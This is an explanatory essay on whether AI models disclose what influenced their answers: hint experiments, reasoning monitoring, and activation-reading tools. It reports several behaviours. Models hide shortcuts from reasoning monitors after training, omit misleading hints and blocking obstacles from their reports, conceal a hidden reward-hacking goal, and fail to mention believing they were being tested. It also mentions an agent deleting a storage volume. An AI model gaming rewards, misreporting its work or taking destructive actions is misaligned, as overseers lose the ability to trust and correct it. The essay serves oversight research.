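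Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome". It had no access to the model's activations beyond the fixed codes for those names, and no indication that the prompt contained an error. It scored 50% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. Some names may be more familiar to models than others, which would be enough to make the labels predictable. A correct report about a model's internal state can therefore come entirely from the input, in which case an outsider who reads the same input can be just as accurate.

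None of these studies included a server fault. A fair test of whether a model can detect one would need a similar control. Researchers could run the same model on a healthy server, on a faulty one, and on a healthy one with something strange in the prompt. The model's reports would be useful only if they singled out the faulty server.

### What reasoning text leaves out

Hint experiments test whether models report a cause they can read in the prompt. Researchers add a misleading hint to a question and check whether a model that followed the hint reports doing so. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open models.

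| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning text and answer | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

The answers alone left out the hint about two-thirds of the time. In most of those cases, the reasoning text acknowledged it, which is a strong argument for keeping that text. The rate of omission from the answers varied widely, and exceeded 90% for some combinations of model and hint. A model can also mention a hint without saying that it changed the answer, so even the acknowledgements may not be correct explanations.

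These figures suggest that a harness that deletes old reasoning, as Claude Code's did in the spring of 2026, would remove the model's only acknowledgement of the hint at the time it answered in more than half of these cases. The hint itself may still be in the context, so if a user asks about the answer two turns later, the model could still point to the hint as a likely influence.

A model may be better at reporting flaws in its reasoning when it reads that reasoning as if someone else had written it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected questions on which models had used plainly illogical steps without admitting it, then gave each model its own work to check in a separate chat. DeepSeek R1 flagged an illogical step in both of its confirmed cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in all 13 of its. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models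 know they are making logical errors.

The evidence for Claude is weaker than it looks because, of the 69 answers tested, Claude also flagged 40 of the 56 that had no confirmed error of this kind. Flagging that many answers would catch most of the real errors anyway. DeepSeek R1 was more selective, flagging 34 of its 170 answers without a confirmed error, but it had only two confirmed errors to find. Spotting an error in a separate chat also doesn't show that the model noticed it while writing.

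Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its reasoning text as well. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the training was working. However, shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

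This could happen because a model penalised for writing about a shortcut can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, and the second option may not reduce its reward. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode was an accident in a single run, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other models.

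Most training faults, like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic, have visible effects. This one reduced the evidence of a different fault. An investigator who later read the model's reasoning to check whether it had cheated would have found less evidence, and the model would have had no record of the penalty that made it disclose less.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a milder problem involving faults in an agent's surroundings. In two tests described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, so the models presumably had the information but did not report it. Such instructions would not help a model report a misrouted request.

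### Reading activations instead of asking

When a model leaves something out of both its answer and its reasoning, developers can also examine its activations. In an early example, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the programs that score replies in training, by exploiting their biases. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found features for it inside the model.

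Finding features takes a lot of work. In 2025, a person needed a few hours to understand a trace of a prompt only tens of words long. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method that turns activations into ordinary sentences. It uses two copies of the model. The first receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*, so the description has to contain the information needed to reconstruct *h*.

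This training does not require the descriptions to be true as a human reader would understand them, so the two copies could in principle settle on phrases that work as a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models, and they used other methods to check the findings they cared about. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and did not say so.

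By December 2026, the need for such tools had grown. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models may now do more of their thinking without showing it in their reasoning text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

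Lindsey also expects this research to help with investigations into why a model misbehaved, which often depend on what it was "thinking" when it acted. The PocketOS agent ran on Opus 4.6, a model for which Anthropic had built a translator. With the agent's activations from just before the deletion, investigators might have been able to check whether it really believed that the volume belonged only to staging.
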